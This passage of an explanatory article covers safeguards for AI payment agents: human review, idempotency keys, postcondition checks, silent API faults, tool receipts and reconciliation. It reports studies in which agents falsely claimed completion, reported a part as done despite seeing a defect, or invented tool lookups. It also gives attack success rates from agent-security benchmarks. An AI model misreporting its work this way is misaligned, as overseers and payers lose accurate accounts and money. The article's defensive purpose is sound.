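Human approval adds protection only if the person can recognise a bad payment. At Bybit, several authorised people approved the theft because they all saw the same false description. A person who reads an agent's summary of a forged invoice has even less information than one who reads the invoice.

The FinVault results depend on this too. With FinHarness, the agent referred 22 of the 107 attacks to a person, and the benchmark counts all 22 as stopped. If the person had believed the attacker's story every time, 38 attacks (35.5%) would have succeeded instead of 16. That is close to the 38.3% success rate without FinHarness, although the agent may have referred some attacks to a person there too.

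Jia and colleagues also tested LlamaFirewall, a set of safety filters that asked for human review at 158 of 311 steps in the attacks. No people took part, so the researchers worked out results for two ways of handling these requests. When the agent received the requests as advice, 40.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent approved 50.5% of legitimate cases. When every request counted as a refusal, these figures fell to 5.6% and 26.2%. A careful reviewer could do better than either, but only with enough information to tell attacks from legitimate cases.

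An approval request should therefore include evidence that didn't come through the agent. For a changed bank account, the software could show the old and new numbers from the company's own file, along with the result of a callback. If nobody has made the callback, the software should note that in the request and keep the approve button disabled.

### The burden of false alarms

Reviewers also need time for each case, which false alarms can use up. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 10 are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

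- True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real. Reviewing all 109 at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours. As with failed name matches, reviewers may then start approving payments out of habit.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because harmful cases are far more common in them than in ordinary work. In the ToolSafe test, nearly half of the tool calls were unsafe, so 339 of PROVISO's 344 alarms were correct. At the same error rates, the company's 10,000 payments would produce about 10 true alarms and 136 false ones.

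Measurements of add-on scanners show the same effect. One of the scanners that Yan and colleagues compared with PROVISO caught all 150 malicious add-ons but also flagged 124 of the 1,500 harmless ones. Almost half of its alarms were false, even though as many as one add-on in eleven was malicious.

The company can reduce the burden by sending only riskier payments to the check. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 payments go to new or changed accounts, and these include 8 of the 10 bad ones:

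| Payments checked | Bad payments among them | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 500 to new or changed accounts | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The reviewer now has 12 cases instead of 109, and most of them are bad payments. But the company catches two fewer bad payments, so it still needs spending limits and automatic comparisons for the other 9,500 payments.

### Scaling checks to amount and reversibility

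A review is worth its cost if

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *h* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the flagged payment is bad, *L* is the amount, *r* is the share the payer would expect to recover, *h* is the chance that the reviewer recognises a bad payment and *c* is the cost of the review.

With the 8% chance from the first example, a $10 review pays for itself above about $120 if the payment is irreversible and the reviewer catches every bad payment. If the payer expects to recover 80% of the money, perhaps through a card dispute, the threshold rises to about $600. Both thresholds double if the reviewer catches only half of the bad payments. If the reviewer sees only the forged invoice, *h* may be close to zero, and the review isn't worth its cost at almost any amount.

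The formula treats each payment separately, so it undervalues reviewing a small first payment to a changed account. Many small payments can also add up to a large loss, so the software should compare both each amount and the day's total with the threshold.

The owner also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. For an irreversible payment, the software should treat silence as a refusal, since a late fee usually costs much less than a transfer to a thief. For a small card purchase from a familiar shop, the owner might reasonably let the agent go ahead.

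## Checking what the payment did

A bank's reply to a payment instruction is another report about the record. "Accepted" may mean only that the bank has received the instruction, and the bank may have moved the money even if no reply arrives. An agent therefore needs to run a postcondition check, which means reading the record after an action to see whether it had the intended effect.

### When a payment request times out

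Suppose an agent tells a bank to pay Hill Supplies $400 from an account that holds $1,500. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it sends the same instruction again, the bank treats it as a new payment:

- Balance before the payment: $1,500
- After the first request: $1,500 − $400 = $1,100
- After the blind retry: $1,100 − $400 = $700

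An idempotency key, an identifier that marks repeats of one request, prevents the second payment. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. On a retry, the bank recognises the key, returns the original result and leaves the balance at $1,100. If the first request never reached the bank, the retry makes the payment. Adyen and Lead Bank support such keys.

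A timeout can also mean that the bank is still working on the request. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually looked up the record before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. The lookup found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests went through.

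Li proves that lookups alone cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose one request has been lost and another will go through in two hours. Until then, every lookup gives the same answer for both. An agent that retries after an hour will correctly replace the lost request but duplicate the delayed one.

The table shows how often agents completed the task with no duplicates when a request was delayed. The times are for the variable delay.

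| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

The remaining duplicates with keys came from agents that used the keys incorrectly. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key did. The simulated billing service accepted keys from the start, so an agent whose bank supports them should do better than the 56% figure suggests.

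Automatic retries can do harm. When Li added software that resent failed requests without notifying the model, the share of runs completed without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Developers should therefore check whether the agent's connection software retries payments by default and, if so, whether it reuses the original request's key.

### Keeping the key valid

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives two conditions that can justify a retry: a valid key protects it, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and cannot take effect later. An empty search result does not prove that the first attempt had no effect or that it cannot take effect later.

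They also found that a model may choose the wrong key. In simulated software tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna was given the correct key and an invalid one. It reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such errors. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should still store and attach the key, so that a payment doesn't depend on how a key is labelled.

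Keys also expire. According to *Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in the older version of its interface, and reusing a key after its removal can start a new payment. Lead Bank's keys last 48 hours. If an agent sends a payment at 5 p.m. on Friday, crashes, and retries at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and neither period protects the retry. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard lets each server choose how long to keep keys. The developer therefore has to compare that period with the longest possible delay before a retry, including time offline.

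If the outcome of a payment is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The customer should look up the payment, and contact Stripe if the outcome is still unclear. A "500" server error also leaves the outcome unknown, because the payment may have gone through. With the older interface, a retry with the same key returns the saved error, even if Stripe has since completed the payment.

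Keys prevent only repeats of the same request. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematical check of x402, AP2 and two similar protocols that found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. The researchers note that many violations appear only when steps combine, for example through retries or simultaneous sessions. Developers should therefore test interrupted and repeated payments as well as ordinary ones.

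### True, false and unknown

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that runs a postcondition check between an agent and its tools. After an ambiguous reply, the software waits briefly and reads the record. If the intended effect is there, it reports success. If the effect is missing, it repeats the request with the same key. If it can't tell, it waits and checks again.

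The check has to cover every important detail. A search for any payment to Hill Supplies might find last month's, so the software should compare the payee, amount and invoice number. For a bank payment, the three answers could work like this:

| What the bank's record shows | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A completed payment with the right details | True | Mark the invoice as paid |
| A final rejection or cancellation | False | Correct the cause, then pay again |
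| A pending payment, no entry, or no response from the bank | Unknown | Keep the money reserved and check again |

The software should classify a payment with no entry as "unknown" because the payment may still be in progress. The software can also retry with the original key while that key is valid.

Treating "unknown" as failure can cause a duplicate payment that no idempotency key will prevent. If the agent concludes that a transfer failed and pays the same invoice by card, the card company cannot connect the two payments. The published procedure carries this risk because it returns "failure" if the answer is still unknown after the last permitted check. For a payment, it should return "unknown" and leave the case open.

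The researchers tested the method on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. The comparison was biased towards the method because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Across all fault levels, only four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant.

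In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as the full method, producing duplicates in 20% of runs compared with the full method's 28%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check. Li tried a similar safeguard on newer models and found little improvement in the strongest ones, which already checked before retrying.

### Comparing all the changes with what was approved

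A payment can succeed and still change something that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The database updates the invoice, but an automatic rule inside the database also creates a notification, which a check of the invoice alone would miss.

Their system, EffectMatch, compares a list of approved changes, *A*, with a list of observed changes, *E*:

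- **Exact:** *E* is complete and equals *A*.
- **Diverged:** *E* is complete but differs from *A*.
- **Indeterminate:** the system cannot establish that *E* is complete.

When a database allows it, EffectMatch runs the command without making the changes permanent. It saves the changes only if they exactly match the approved list, and otherwise cancels them. The list has to come from the user or the company's software. If the agent wrote it, EffectMatch would only be checking that the agent did what it intended.

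The researchers tested EffectMatch on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks for which they had worked out the correct changes beforehand. It saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 incorrect ones. In one test, they changed a refund from 35 to 36, and EffectMatch rejected the result. A system that cancelled changes only after a tool error accepted all 117 incorrect results, because none of them had caused an error.

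In a larger test on 206 tasks, EffectMatch also made no mistakes. But the approved changes came from earlier correct runs, so the test shows that the comparison works but doesn't show that a company could easily list the right changes for every new task.

EffectMatch is better suited to a company's own books than to a bank transfer, because the company usually can't hold the bank's changes for inspection. When a remote system has already acted, EffectMatch can only record the mismatch and block later steps. Blocking those steps can still prevent further harm, for example by stopping an agent from shipping goods or issuing a refund based on a faulty payment.

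### When the lookup answers a different question

The postcondition check relies on a tool that may return the wrong information. Suppose the agent searches for payments for invoice 1047, but the bank's interface doesn't apply the invoice filter and returns every payment to the supplier. The agent may conclude that it has already paid the invoice.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports silent errors, such as ignored filters and shortened lists, in 11 of 15 public research interfaces. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned counts up to 691 times too large. None of the 15 belonged to a bank, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are in payments.

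The researchers' system, SilentGuard, sends extra queries to test whether the interface applied each filter. For a count with one condition, the test is

matching records + non-matching records = all records.

Suppose an account has 300 payments, 12 of them to Hill Supplies. An agent counts the payments to Hill Supplies with one query and all other payments with another. If the filter works, the counts are 12 and 288, which add up to 300. If the interface ignores the filter in both queries, each count is 300 and the sum is 600, so the agent can tell that something is wrong.

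If the test fails twice, SilentGuard withholds the count from the model. Across seven open models, wrong answers to questions with these faults fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. A warning that left the count visible reduced them only to 70.1%. Agents often mentioned the warning but reported the count anyway, much as agents in earlier tests voiced doubts about false tool results but still used them.

SilentGuard avoided errors mainly by refusing to answer. Correct answers to the faulty questions also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the system usually concluded that it could not determine the count. Refusing is acceptable for a payment if the agent then holds the money and tries another source. The tests covered counts and lists, not whether a payment had happened. SilentGuard did less well on new kinds of fault, where it released wrong answers in 24.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% without it.

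Dip and colleagues also tried sending every call twice. In one set of simulated tasks, this repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times with SilentGuard. Repeating a lookup is usually harmless, but software must not automatically repeat a payment.

### When an agent reports that it is done

An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence. In Li's tests, agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

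Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, measured such claims precisely, but in computer-aided design rather than payments. Four models wrote code for mechanical parts from written descriptions, and software measured the results. With one attempt per task and no measurements to see, the models claimed completion in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 of the 156 (14.1%), the model claimed to have finished a valid part that failed at least one requirement, which the researchers count as a silent failure. The rate was 11.1% when one task with an ambiguous description was excluded.

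In another set-up, the software accepted a model's claim of completion only after the model had seen measurements of its final part. Silent failures fell to 3.2%, and the share of correct claims rose from 64% to 96%. When models received the same measurements but could claim completion without measuring the final version, only 68% of their claims were correct.

The rates may not apply to payments, but a developer can use the same rule. The software should accept "paid" only after a check, run after the agent's last action, confirms that the payment went through. The software should judge the result itself because an agent can see evidence of a failure and still report success. One model noted that a hole was only half the required length and still reported the part as done.

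### What a tool receipt proves

A model may also report a lookup it never made. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the software running the tools create a signed receipt for every call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. It also lists facts from the reply, such as a count or a price. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt.

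Suppose an agent reports that it found no earlier payment to Hill Supplies. Software can look for a receipt from the bank's search tool and compare the claim with the reply recorded in it. If there is no receipt, or if the reply listed a payment, the claim is false.

On 1,800 artificial examples, the system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It raised false alarms on 4% of correct responses. Basu inserted the errors deliberately, so the rates may differ for errors that agents make on their own.

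A receipt shows that a tool was called and what it returned, but not whether the result was true. If a faulty payment tool returns "completed" for a payment that never happened, the receipt will still be valid. Receipts also have limited value in a dispute with a bank. The same secret key creates and checks the signature, so the company could have written the receipt itself. Receipts are more useful for finding out what an agent did before it crashed, including which payment requests still have no confirmed outcome.

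### Reconciling payments with the record

After each batch of payments, software should match every request the agent sent with an entry in the bank's record, because comparing the balances before and after the batch can miss errors. Suppose an agent owes $400 each to Hill Supplies and Reed Printing but pays Hill Supplies twice. The balance falls by the expected $800, even though Hill Supplies has been overpaid and Reed Printing hasn't been paid.

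To make matching easier, Stripe recommends attaching a local identifier, such as an order number, when creating a payment. The software should then look for three kinds of discrepancy:

- **A request with no entry in the record:** the outcome is unknown until the bank confirms that the payment cannot still go through.
- **An entry with no matching request:** the agent may have lost its notes in a crash, or someone else may have made the payment.
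- **A matched pair with different details:** the bank or a tool may have changed the amount or payee, or the agent may have recorded them wrongly.

Once the software finds an error, it should stop further payments to that payee and alert a person. An honest supplier that was overpaid can often return the excess or deduct it from the next invoice. The other remedies depend on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Mistaken payment to an honest recipient | Suspected fraud |
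|---|---|---|
| Card | Ask for a refund, then dispute the charge if the seller refuses and there is a valid ground | Report the charge to the card issuer |
| US batch transfer (ACH) | Ask the bank for a reversal within five banking days, if the error qualifies | Make the same request at once, before the account is empty |
| US wire transfer | Ask the recipient to return the money and the bank to seek cancellation | Ask the bank for a recall and report the fraud to the FBI, which may be able to get the money frozen |
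| US instant payment | Ask the bank to send a request for return | Make the same request at once and report the fraud |
| Blockchain transfer | Try to replace it if it is still pending; after finality, ask the recipient to send the money back | Try to replace it if it is still pending, and report the receiving address to the police |

The agent should not try to correct the error with another payment on its own authority. EffectMatch treats any correction as a new action that needs new approval, and a correcting payment also needs its own idempotency key. The company should record each recovery request, or it may receive both a refund from the supplier and a reversal from the bank. It can close the case when the returned money appears in the record.
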